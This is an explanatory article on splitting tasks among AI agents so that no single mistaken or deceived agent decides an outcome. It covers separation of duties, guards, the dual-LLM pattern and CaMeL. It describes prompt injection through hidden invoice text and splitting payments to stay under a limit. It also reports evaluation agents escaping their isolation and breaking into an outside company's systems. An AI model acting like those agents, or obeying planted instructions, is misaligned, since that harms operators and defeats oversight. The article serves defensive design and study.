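# Dividing functions among AI agents to limit concentrated error and manipulation

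## What it means to divide work among AI agents as a safeguard

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through tools such as a database or a payment system, and observing the result. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work, information or requests to one another. Dividing work among agents is a safeguard when it prevents any one agent, whether mistaken or deceived, from deciding a consequential outcome alone.

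Concentrated error is a mistake that decides the outcome because the component that makes it is also responsible for catching it. When a component checks its own work, it often misses the same faults it missed while doing the work. Manipulation means using deceptive input or advice to steer a decision, and it can start outside or inside the system. An outsider can mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). An agent can also mislead people or other agents, for example by reporting a check that it never ran.

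### A claim with a hidden instruction

Suppose an insurer handles claims with four agents. An intake agent reads the documents and records the facts. An assessor decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. A payment agent sends the money, and an auditor reviews the file. A customer claims 40,000 dollars and attaches a repair invoice that contains the word "approve" in white text on a white background. A person looking at the page would miss the word, but software that extracts the text from the file would pick it up.

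Suppose one agent does all four jobs. When it reads the invoice, the hidden word enters the same text as the insurer's instructions. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other text, so the agent may treat the word as an order. If it does, it assesses the claim already inclined to approve it and writes reasons to match. It also holds the login for the payment system, so it pays the claim. When it audits the claim, it reads a file it wrote itself, with the reasons in order and the hidden word still in its context. The attacker therefore has to mislead the agent only once, even though the insurer's records show four completed steps.

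The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the agent misreads an invoice for 4,000 dollars as one for 40,000, the assessment, the payment and the audit all start from the wrong figure.

Splitting the work among four agents makes this outcome less likely, but how much less depends on each handoff, the point where one agent passes work, information or authority to another. If the intake agent copies the whole invoice into its report, the hidden word reaches the assessor too. If the payment agent pays whatever the assessor requests, an attacker needs to fool only the assessor.

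### Separation of duties

Accountants faced this problem long before software developers did, and they addressed it with separation of duties, which means arranging a task so that no single party can both carry out and approve the same consequential act. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, tells managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. A cashier who also kept the ledger could take money and alter the record to match. In an example from the *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, Robert, a local government employee, handles cash but cannot change the accounts or move funds between them, and the three colleagues who share the other banking duties have no access to customers' payments. For computer systems, GAO adds that no individual should control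 all the critical stages of a process, as the single claims agent does.

The political version of the idea puts more weight on motive. Madison defended the proposed US constitution in *Federalist, no. 51* (1788), arguing that each branch of government should have "a will of its own" and that its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for appointment or pay. He added that members also need the legal means and personal motives to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison saw the same policy in private affairs, wherever people arrange offices so that each can check another.

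Separating offices does not by itself give them the power to check one another. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the origins of the US constitution, explains that the American system departed from a "pure" separation, in which each branch performs only its own function. The president can veto laws, the Senate must consent to treaties, and Congress can impeach a president. The insurer needs similar checks, because an auditor that reads files only after the money is paid out is too late to prevent a loss and can only report it. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards, and tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

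Auditors treat separation of duties as incomplete protection because it fails when the separated parties conspire. GAO concedes that separation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, since two or more employees may act together. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, includes the same caveat and states that safeguards can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

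Conspiracy is also common. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found two or more perpetrators in 49% of the 2,402 investigated cases it analysed. The median loss was 55,000 dollars with one perpetrator, 125,000 with two and 324,000 with three or more. Losses were higher when the accomplice was a customer or a vendor than when it was another employee. The ACFE thinks losses probably increase partly because accomplices are better able to get round controls. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since people may also recruit accomplices because the sum at stake is large.

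### Three reasons to divide work

Developers split a job among agents to gain speed or skill, to catch mistakes, or to limit what one compromised agent can do. People often confuse these purposes, but a design that serves one may not serve the others.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a claims system promoted mainly for its speed. The insurer launched it in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars over spoiled food. The system has seven agents: a planner, a cyber agent that oversees data security, and five others that verify coverage, confirm the weather event, look for fraud, calculate the payout and audit the process. A human makes the payment decision. The company reports that processing and settlement time fell by 80%.

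Some of Nemo's roles are also safeguards, above all the human decision. Using more agents is not in itself a safeguard, since an insurer could give seven agents the same payment login, settle claims just as fast and be no safer than with a single agent. The human decision has a weakness too, because the audit agent writes the summary that the human receives, and a reviewer who relied on that summary alone would inherit its mistakes.

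Catching an agent's mistakes requires review by a second agent that is likely to see what the first one missed. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing system in which one agent drafts documents and another checks their claims against the sources. The checking agent reported fabrication in 52% of the drafts it received. Waites presents the results as observations of a working system, not as a controlled experiment. They do not establish how many of the objections were right, or how a single agent would have done on the same tasks.

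The value of a second agent's review also depends on whether the two agents fail on the same cases. Suppose an assessor wrongly approves 50 claims in every 1,000. A reviewer that misses one bad approval in ten, independently of the assessor's errors, would let five wrong payments through, while one that fails on exactly the same cases as the assessor would let through all 50.

Limits on what a compromised agent can do work even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. *Parallax* (2026) applies privilege separation, which divides a program so that the part most exposed to attack has few rights. The technique is known from the remote-login program OpenSSH. The language model runs in one process and can only propose actions, while a second process validates each proposal and executes those that pass. An attacker who takes over the model can therefore propose actions but not execute them. *L3M*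 (2026), which describes a software environment for running agents, uses a similar split for building programs. One agent builds a program but cannot run it, another runs it but cannot change it, and neither has access to the network.

The insurer could get a similar limit from a guard, which is ordinary software that checks a proposed action against a rule and can block it. A guard that refuses any payment above 10,000 dollars without a person's signature would stop the 40,000-dollar payment until someone signed, even if the hidden word had fooled all four agents. Unlike the second look, which makes a wrong payment less likely, the guard limits how large one can be.

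Dividing work among AI agents is a safeguard only when it helps catch mistakes or limit damage, and these two aims can conflict. An auditor allowed to read an entire file is well placed to find mistakes, but it is also exposed to every hidden instruction in that file.

### How the idea entered AI research

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler challenged the picture of advanced AI as a single agent and proposed that many AI services, which can compete with and check one another, could provide the same abilities. Later frameworks for language-model agents were mostly designed to increase capability. MetaGPT, for instance, assigned agents the roles of product manager, architect and engineer to write software. Waites recounts that Malfa and colleagues criticised such work in 2025 for focusing on splitting up tasks and neglecting the principles that make coordination reliable. Waites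 instead took human organisations as the model, because they are structured to compensate for unreliable individuals.

Other authors in 2026 described the same idea in terms of institutions, meaning the rules, roles, permissions, records and sanctions that surround agents rather than the models inside them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, builds on *Institutional AI* (2026) by Pierucci and colleagues and draws seven design principles from social science, including separating functions such as producing work and evaluating it. In parallel work from computer security, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces separation of duties from accounting to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and then to Microsoft's guidance for AI systems, which gives the example of one agent preparing financial transactions and another validating them.

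### What changes when the parties are software

Dividing work among AI agents costs less than dividing it among people. GAO lets managers substitute other controls where they have too few staff to separate duties, and Madison accepted some departures from strict independence because of the difficulty and expense. The system Waites describes took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and checking to finish a successful project, at a mean cost of 29 cents.

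Separation can also be enforced more strictly among agents than among people. A bank that separates its advisers from its traders, or a journal that hides authors' names from reviewers, relies on people to obey the rule. As Waites points out, a developer can leave the function for retrieving certain documents out of an agent's tools, so that no instruction will enable the agent to read them. Similarly, in *L3M* an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that run agents, two people must approve the policies, and no agent can write to the repository that holds them. An attacker who controlled an agent would still have to compromise both people to change the policies.

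These limits depend on the code that enforces them. OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, but Törnberg reports that they discovered an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Restricting AI agents' access is easier than giving them the motives that help divided work serve as a safeguard among people. Madison relied on office-holders to defend their own positions, and employers can threaten a dishonest cashier with dismissal. In the cases that ACFE studied, 68% of perpetrators were dismissed. An agent has no career to protect, and Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which weakens reputation as an incentive and makes sanctions hard to enforce. Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest with identifiable people or organisations that operate the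 agents.

It is also not obvious how many separate parties a system contains. Unlike two accountants, several agents may be copies of one model, and a sentence that fools one copy may fool them all. An analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* observes that separating duties works among humans because a person cannot approve their own request, whereas agents can do so by routing it through each other.

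A rule that software enforces without exception can still produce a wrong result if the facts it receives are false. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* warns that an agent which falsifies the context it transmits obtains "a deterministic and false verdict". Suppose the insurer's guard releases money only when the file records an approval. If the intake agent has copied the hidden word into the approval field, the guard applies its rule correctly and releases the 40,000 dollars.

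## Deciding which functions to separate

The insurer first has to decide whether to divide the claims work at all. It could give one agent every tool and let it choose what to do next. It could build a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software chooses every step and calls a language model at set points, for instance to extract the figures from an invoice and then to compare them with the policy. Or it could use several agents that each plan their own part of the job and pass on the result.

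### The case for and against several agents

The main argument for dividing the work is that a single agent concentrates too much risk. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that safety problems can get worse when intelligence is both centralised (a few agents govern the system) and concentrated (a few agents start and perform the complex actions). Their example is an agent that chooses among many software tools. It needs a highly capable model to understand and compare them all, and the researchers think this raises the chance of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended). A long list of tools also makes the agent more likely to call one that does not exist. If other agents manage the tools, the agent that deals with the user can be simpler.

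However, every added agent creates new ways to fail. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents working on the same accounts, one assuming that the financial year ends in December and the other in March. The agent that combines their work receives conflicting results but cannot see the assumptions behind them. At the insurer, one agent might record a repair quote with sales tax included, and the next might add the tax again. Xian and colleagues also consider agent systems easier to manipulate than a single model, partly because they are sensitive to a single defective component.

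A fixed workflow avoids some of these problems. Xian and colleagues compare two ways of building medical systems. One assigns an agent to each specialty and combines their opinions, which lets the system pick the right experts for a case and have them debate. The other assigns agents to the steps of a standard procedure. Because the order of work is predictable, developers can find a faulty step more easily and enforce compliance rules. Most insurance claims also follow a standard procedure, so the insurer has good reason to let ordinary software decide the order of the steps, even if agents carry them out.

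### What controlled comparisons found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using the same tools and prompts and matching the computing budget. In the independent design, agents worked in parallel and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinating agent handed out the work and combined the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another. The hybrid design had a coordinator and some direct exchange between agents. The study covered 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks.

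On average, the multi-agent designs did almost as well as the single agent (a relative difference of -0.3%), but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator and its team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. The agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning test, the success rate fell from 57% to 17% with independent agents, and even the best multi-agent design reached only 35%. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The centralised team divided the work among three agents. One handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third carried out the only necessary step.

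Extra agents also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs on which the single agent averaged 52%, all four multi-agent designs did 2% to 15% worse. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Single agents have since become much better, so if the pattern holds, a team would now raise the success rate on fewer tasks.

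Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These multiples, drawn from the text the agents produced while working, estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The multi-agent designs failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. Error amplification also did not help predict performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

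Their formula for choosing a design is also better at ranking the options than at predicting their scores. It picked the best design in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only 37% of the variation in performance. Two of the six benchmarks used just 20 tasks for each combination.

More agents are evidently not enough, and the rules that connect them also matter. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act. The group solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems at first and 57% after adapting through practice, while a single agent using the same model solved 51.9%. When the researchers removed parts of the bidding system, performance generally fell. They have not yet compared the group with a single model given the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

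Both studies measured how well agents complete ordinary tasks. They show how dividing the work may improve or reduce performance, but they did not test whether it would stop an attacker who had deceived one of the agents. An insurer could reasonably accept a slightly lower success rate in exchange for that protection.

The results do suggest where to avoid a split. Deciding whether an exclusion applies, and how it changes the amount owed, takes a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so the insurer should probably leave it to one assessor. The payment agent, however, needs only the decision and not the reasoning behind it, so separating payment from assessment has little downside and leaves the assessor unable to pay anyone. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues similarly let agents divide work freely inside a trust boundary, meaning a part of the system whose output others will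 check, but require a review whenever work crosses that boundary.

### Separating judgements that need different standards

Törnberg proposes functional differentiation, which means separating functions that call for different standards of judgement or create conflicting incentives, while keeping them coordinated. Institutions often combine such functions. Examples include producing work and evaluating it, or judging the quality of something and deciding how much money or attention it should receive.

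Scientific journals illustrate the second split. An editor traditionally decides both whether the evidence supports a finding and whether the finding is important enough to print. Limited space gave journals some reason to combine these decisions, but as a result sound replications and negative results often went unpublished. Törnberg suggests that journals for AI researchers should publish whatever meets the standard of evidence and use importance only to rank it. The insurer faces a similar conflict if one agent decides both whether a claim is valid and how to keep the month's payouts within budget, because that agent has a reason to find exclusions. A separate agent could decide which claims need closer investigation but have no power to decide whether the policy covers them.

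Törnberg's other six principles are that:

- participants who benefit from shared resources should contribute to them;
- those who hold authority should account for their decisions and face appeals;
- judgements should come from diverse and independent sources;
- criticism should lead to correction;
- people should set the purposes and acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods;
- institutions should revise their rules as they learn how agents respond to them.

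Törnberg presents all seven principles as propositions to test, since agents may not respond to rules as people do. Törnberg proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules to test whether functional differentiation makes judgements more reliable without harming coordination. Törnberg also designed and operates MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles. It illustrates the principles but is not yet evidence that they work.

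### A working system of planners, executors and critics

The system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe is already in commercial use for financial analysis. It has more than 50 agents, and it separates the main roles as follows:

1. A planner turns the user's request into a series of steps and writes down in advance the tests that the result must pass.
2. The user approves the plan. The software will not start work without this approval.
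3. Writer agents produce code, and executors run it on the data.
4. Critics compare the output with the tests. Each critic can reject work in its own field, which sends it back to the team for another attempt.
5. If the team keeps failing, the system returns the problem to the user.

No agent can approve code it wrote, and ordinary software controls the order of the steps. The weak point is the list of tests, because if the planner leaves one out, every critic works from an incomplete list. The user who approves the plan has the best chance of noticing the omission.

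The study examined 522 sessions with real users. In 130 of them, the work passed at the first attempt. Critics sent work back in the other 392, and users eventually accepted the result in 351 of these and rejected it in 41. The reported success rate of 92.1% counts both the 130 first-attempt passes and the 351 later acceptances. Nearly all the corrections came from a critic that reviewed code. The last critic, which judged the finished output, caught only 7 of the 48 faulty results that reached it.

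The success rate probably overstates the system's true accuracy because it counts every result that users did not reject, including any with mistakes nobody noticed. The authors also could not measure how often critics rejected good work, so the 392 sessions should not all be counted as errors that the critics found.

A small comparison with a single agent gives more direct evidence. The task was to match nine invoices with an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy. The single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the multi-agent system in 18 of 20. The authors asked the single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, and in three of them it switched to a wrong one. This supports the idea that agents are poor judges of their own work. But it was one task with few trials, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the authors call these comparisons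 illustrative. They also work for Isotopes AI and were testing their own system.

Checking adds expense and time. In the sessions where critics sent work back, the repeated attempts made up 38.6% of what customers paid. The multi-agent system took 4.2 minutes on the invoice task, while the single agent took one or two.

### Designs that separate proposing from acting

Drexler gives people a larger part in choosing between plans. In his "open agency", a later version of the AI services idea, people give several generative models a goal, and the models produce competing plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help to select one. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a limited task, a schedule and a budget. Independent monitors evaluate the results and guide changes to the plan, while people continue to direct and develop the whole system.

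Competition between plans makes a bad proposal less dangerous, because the system discards most of what the models produce. The planners must also explain their plans to the critics and to the agents that will carry them out, and Drexler regards a poor explanation as good grounds for rejection. He thinks a single agent is often adequate for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving, and intends the open agency for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. By the same reasoning, the insurer might ask several assessors for competing proposals on a disputed 40,000-dollar claim but would waste money doing so for a freezer of spoiled food. Drexler argues for the open agency as a design and reports no experiment with it.

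The AAM/5C model in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) separates proposing from acting more strictly. It is designed for large companies whose agents run parts of their computer systems. An agent proposes an action, and a separate policy component applies written rules to decide whether to authorise it. If the policy component authorises the action, another component issues a token permitting it. A checkpoint in front of the target system verifies the token before the action can take place. If the insurer used this design, the assessor could propose a payment of 4,000 dollars, but the payment system would reject any instruction without a token.

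The design guarantees that every action passing a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation if every route to an action has a working checkpoint, nobody has stolen the keys that protect the tokens, and the system carries out exactly the action that the checkpoint verified. Even then, the authorisation may rest on false information. Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, offers the model as a concept and reports no measurements. The book's performance figures, such as repairing faults in under a minute, are targets for future tests.

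### Who may change the rules

A system can separate every operational role and still leave one party in control if that party can rewrite the rules. The insurer's guard stops unsigned payments above 10,000 dollars, but an agent that can raise the limit to 50,000 can get the 40,000-dollar claim approved without tampering with the payment system. The AAM/5C model leaves policymaking to people, but two other proposals give institutions and agents a larger role in it.

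*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for an agent that plans, executes and evaluates its own work. The paper proposes dividing this power among three branches and enforcing the division with smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite). The legislative branch defines the task and its limits. The executive branch does the work inside protected hardware that can prove which code it ran. The adjudicating branch verifies the result before the system releases it or takes any irreversible action, and refers difficult cases to a body that makes collective decisions through the blockchain.

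In Ruan's design, a separate institution can also update the rules after a violation, and the change applies throughout the system. Bad changes would spread as quickly as good ones, so whoever controls that institution has more power than any agent doing the work. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case of cross-border financial settlement and has not tested it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the paper promotes the NetX platform and its digital token as the way to build such a system.

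*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that belong to different owners. Agents propose, debate and vote on the rules for particular tasks, and turn them into smart contracts. Software carries out the work within those contracts. Humans adjudicate, and the system links every agent to a responsible person, so penalties and rewards reach that person.

AgentCity has three levels of rules. Humans write the foundational contracts, which no agent can change. A second set governs procedures such as voting, and agents write only the third set, which covers specific tasks. Humans also decide, for example, how the system calculates an agent's reputation, how many votes a decision needs and when software should freeze suspicious work. Agents decide budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Ruan and Zhang conclude that agents control the work but not the rules for evaluating agents.

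The quality threshold weakens this conclusion. If the insurer's agents could decide how much evidence counts as a proper assessment, they could pass more claims by lowering the standard, without changing any rule reserved for humans. The system's clerks are another weak point. One of them, the Codifier, translates the agents' agreement into a working contract, so a mistake there could change the terms they agreed to. The clerks have limited powers and leave a public record, but the authors leave reducing the system's reliance on them to later work.

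Ruan and Zhang say that a validation step makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". This could be true of violations the step can recognise, such as a budget above a fixed limit, but a rule can pass every formal test and still defeat the purpose of the system. Their broader claim, that holding each owner responsible will make the whole population of agents behave well, assumes that most owners are reasonable. They describe a pre-registered experiment, with its design fixed in advance, in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited resource. Both work for the NetX Foundation.

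A blockchain makes the most sense when the participants have different owners and no one they all trust to keep the records. An insurer that owns all its agents can get much of the same protection from ordinary access permissions, a log that agents cannot alter, and a requirement that two people approve each change to the rules.

### Limiting each agent's abilities and budget

Dividing roles limits each agent's permissions, but Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should also limit each agent's capabilities. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint on its information, design, resources or available actions prevents it from achieving all of them perfectly or without cost. A calculator, for example, is close to perfect at the arithmetic it supports but cannot prove a theorem. Developers can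 impose hard limits, such as a fixed computing budget or a ban on outside communication, or softer ones, such as a penalty for actions with a large impact.

Without such limits, one component might have enough ability, information and power to dictate to all the others, even though the system looks divided. Limits also make agents easier to test. A tester can check whether a narrow agent accepts the right inputs, uses only its permitted tools and stays within its budget, rather than trying to predict everything a general agent might do. The limits mean less general ability for the same amount of computation, but the authors think the tradeoff is worthwhile.

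Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, could become as powerful as the single agent the design was meant to replace. They suggest giving it a narrow mandate or having several orchestrators check one another. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may need a general agent, which they would use deliberately and not by default. A group of simple agents may also be harder to predict than one model, although the agents' messages are easier for people to read than a model's internal workings.

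The hardest objection to answer is that useful and dangerous abilities may be inseparable. An assessor that can explain why a policy covers a loss can also write a convincing explanation for a false claim. Hyland and colleagues accept that limits on ability cannot fully solve this problem. They propose separating the other things an agent would need to cause harm, for example by keeping knowledge apart from authority and proposals apart from approval. Limits on permissions and budgets are therefore probably more useful to the insurer than attempts to make the assessor less capable. Hyland and colleagues argue from theory and from examples in nature and society, and they do not test their position experimentally.

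A budget has to limit the total as well as each action. Under the insurer's 10,000-dollar limit, an attacker could submit 100 false claims for 9,900 dollars each and collect 990,000 dollars without anyone's signature. A limit on total daily payments would stop this sooner, though it might also delay payments to honest customers after a storm.

### Does one capable component bring back the whole problem?

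Some researchers doubt that division can solve the central problem of AI safety, making highly capable systems do what people intend. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in 2022 to Drexler's plan for separate AI services. He expected that either the services would be too limited to matter, or one of them would be so capable that it contained "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He also expected undivided systems to advance faster and cause a catastrophe before people using the divided ones could prevent it.

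Drexler answers that the open agency divides roles, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he responds to the passage from Soares in the same way, saying that the argument depends on conditions that make collusion between capable systems fragile and does not assume any limit on intelligence.

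Because the components do not have to be weak, this answers the first half of the objection, but not the second. A planner with harmful aims could not carry out its own plan, but it might write one that looked good to the critics and still did damage. Drexler expects separate roles and small steps to make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic, but does not claim that they make alignment unnecessary. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people and software can keep a component in its role when it is more capable than they are.

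The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026 is a reason for caution. According to Törnberg, after the agents got round their isolation, about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information about the evaluation. The case shows that capable agents can find gaps in the barriers around them, but not whether better barriers would have held.

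The objection matters less for an insurer than for someone planning to control a superintelligent system. A payment limit reduces what a dishonest assessor can achieve, and it works the same way however capable the assessor is, as long as the assessor cannot change the limit or get round the guard.

### Dividing the insurer's powers

The insurer can use these ideas to divide its system as shown below. Ordinary software moves each claim from one agent to the next, and the auditor reviews it before payment. The guard releases money only if the file contains both an approval and a completed audit, the amount and bank account match the file, and a person has signed any payment above 10,000 dollars. The last column assumes that an attacker controls only the party in that row.

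| Party | Powers | Powers it lacks | Worst it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Read documents and record the facts | Assess or pay claims | Record a false loss that later agents accept as true |
| Assessor | Decide whether the policy covers the loss and propose an amount | Change the recorded facts or send money | Approve false claims or refuse valid ones, with convincing reasons |
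| Auditor | Compare the file with the documents and stop a payment | Change the file, raise the amount or send money | Let the assessor's mistakes through or block valid claims |
| Payment agent | Send the approved amount to the customer's recorded account | Choose the amount or the account | Delay or withhold payments |
| Person who signs large payments | Approve or refuse payments above 10,000 dollars | Create a claim or change the file | Sign a false claim that the agents have already passed, or refuse valid ones |
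| Rule editor | Change limits, permissions and the agents' instructions | Handle individual claims | Remove the safeguards from every future claim |

Most of these failures lose the insurer money only if a second one occurs. If an attacker takes over the assessor, the auditor may still notice the false claim. A compromised intake agent is more dangerous than its simple job suggests, because an auditor that checked only the facts it recorded would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore needs some access to the original documents, even though this exposes it to hidden instructions.

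The rule editor is the most dangerous role in the table because a false rule affects every claim until someone notices it, whereas a false claim costs the insurer one payment. The insurer should therefore require two people to approve each rule change and let agents only suggest improvements. It also has to check what agents can change outside the official rules document. An agent that can edit its own instructions, update the guard's software or change the customer's recorded bank account can alter how the safeguards work, even if its job description gives it no authority over them.

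## Deciding what each agent may read

For every agent, as for the auditor, the insurer has to weigh what a document adds against the risk of letting the agent read it. The insurer might withhold a document because the agent will judge better without it, or because an attacker may have written part of it. These two reasons require different barriers.

### How knowing less can improve a review

Suppose the assessor drafts a letter refusing part of a claim, and another agent reviews it. A reviewer that has read the engineer's report already has the reason for the refusal, so it may overlook that the letter never gives one. A reviewer with only the letter is in the customer's position and is more likely to notice the gap. Clinical researchers apply the same principle when they keep doctors from knowing which patients received the drug, since knowing could influence the doctors' view of who improved.

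This works only if the reviewer lacks the information. If a developer only instructs an agent not to open the engineer's report, the agent still can, and it may do so if it misreads the instruction or obeys a hidden one that contradicts it. Leaving the retrieval function out of the agent's tools prevents this, but it blocks only the routes the developer thought of. For example, a reviewer that reads the claim notes will see any part of the report quoted there.

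### The Perseverance Composition Engine

The writing system that Waites built, the Perseverance Composition Engine, has a barrier of this kind. Three of its seven agents do the main work:

- The Composer drafts a document from source material.
- The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns a verdict of "substantiated" or "fabricated".
- The Critic reads the draft and the assignment but not the sources, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a reputable journal would be to accept the draft.

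A draft reaches the Critic only after the Corroborator has passed it, and the Composer keeps revising until the score reaches 85. The agents find documents through listing functions, and the Critic has no function that lists the sources. The paper's main text gives it one for feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, but an appendix limits it to the draft and the specifications. If the main text is right, the Critic could see part of a source when a report quotes it.

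Waites ran 474 writing tasks, of which 327 (69%) ended successfully. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 52% as fabricated, a label that covered any draft with at least one claim that the sources did not support, even if the claim was true. Six consecutive projects to document the system's own memory failed this test. One draft described the system as automatically recording how documents were related, but the Corroborator found no such mechanism in the documentation. Waites resolved the problem by improving the documentation, without changing the system. The Critic's scores rose by about 25 points over a mean of 4.3 iterations.

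In one task, the user asked for the main themes and frameworks of a literature review, but the only source was the transcript of a partly failed search, which contained titles, authors and snippets. The Composer's first draft invented some themes, and its second pointed out the mismatch between the request and the source and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected both. The third draft listed the papers accurately, but the Critic scored it 28 because the user had not asked for a list. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. That draft scored 85, and a fuller version of the refusal scored 92.

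Waites concludes that the structure made honesty the highest-scoring option, but the evidence for this is weak because there was no control condition. Waites leaves to future work a comparison with a Critic that has the sources but is told to ignore them. In the impossible task, the Corroborator, which had full access to the source, blocked the invented themes. A Critic with the same access might also have given the bare list a low score.

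Waites also says that nobody had instructed the refusal, but the Composer's prompt forbids fabrication, and a prompt shared by all the agents instructs them to acknowledge uncertainty instead. The system was also writing the paper about itself at the time, so its material included theories of how institutions produce honest behaviour. An earlier project without those theories had the same outcome, but one case is weak evidence. Claude 4.5 models filled every role, so the agents may have shared blind spots.

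The totals are also inconclusive. Waites takes the nearly even split between the two verdicts as a sign of real quality control, but a checker that decided at random could produce the same split. The Critic assigned the scores that rose, and the Composer was trying to satisfy the Critic's feedback. No panel of outside readers graded the drafts. The experiment shows that a developer can run such a barrier cheaply over hundreds of tasks, but not whether the barrier made the documents better.

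### Keeping untrusted text away from agents that can act

Prompt injection exploits what *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls "attribution confusion" between the user's instructions and other text, so defences against it have to depend on who wrote the text. Developers have tried to filter out malicious text or mark it as untrustworthy, but attackers can reword their attacks to get past the filter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences.

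The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model reading the text can do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's instructions and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

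If a user asks for a summary of an email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a label. The privileged model asks for a summary of the labelled content, the quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores the summary under a second label. The privileged model can then tell the controller to display the summary, but it never reads the summary or the email. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on. He later described a related, stricter design in which a separate agent reads each file and may answer only whether the file is relevant, so its answer can be wrong but cannot contain a new instruction.

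Willison called the dual-model pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It was also still vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hidden instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

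### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and presented a system called CaMeL to correct it. As Willison explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), it protects the data as well as the plan:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
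2. An interpreter (ordinary software) runs the program, calling tools and a quarantined model where the program requires them.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each use of a tool, a written policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the action. The system can also ask the user.

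In the example of Bob's document, the address comes from the meeting notes, so the policy can hold the message until the user approves an unfamiliar address. Hidden text cannot add a step to the program, but it can influence which existing branches the interpreter takes. If the insurer's program pays claims under 500 dollars without an inspection, an attacker who changes the recorded amount to 499 dollars avoids the inspection.

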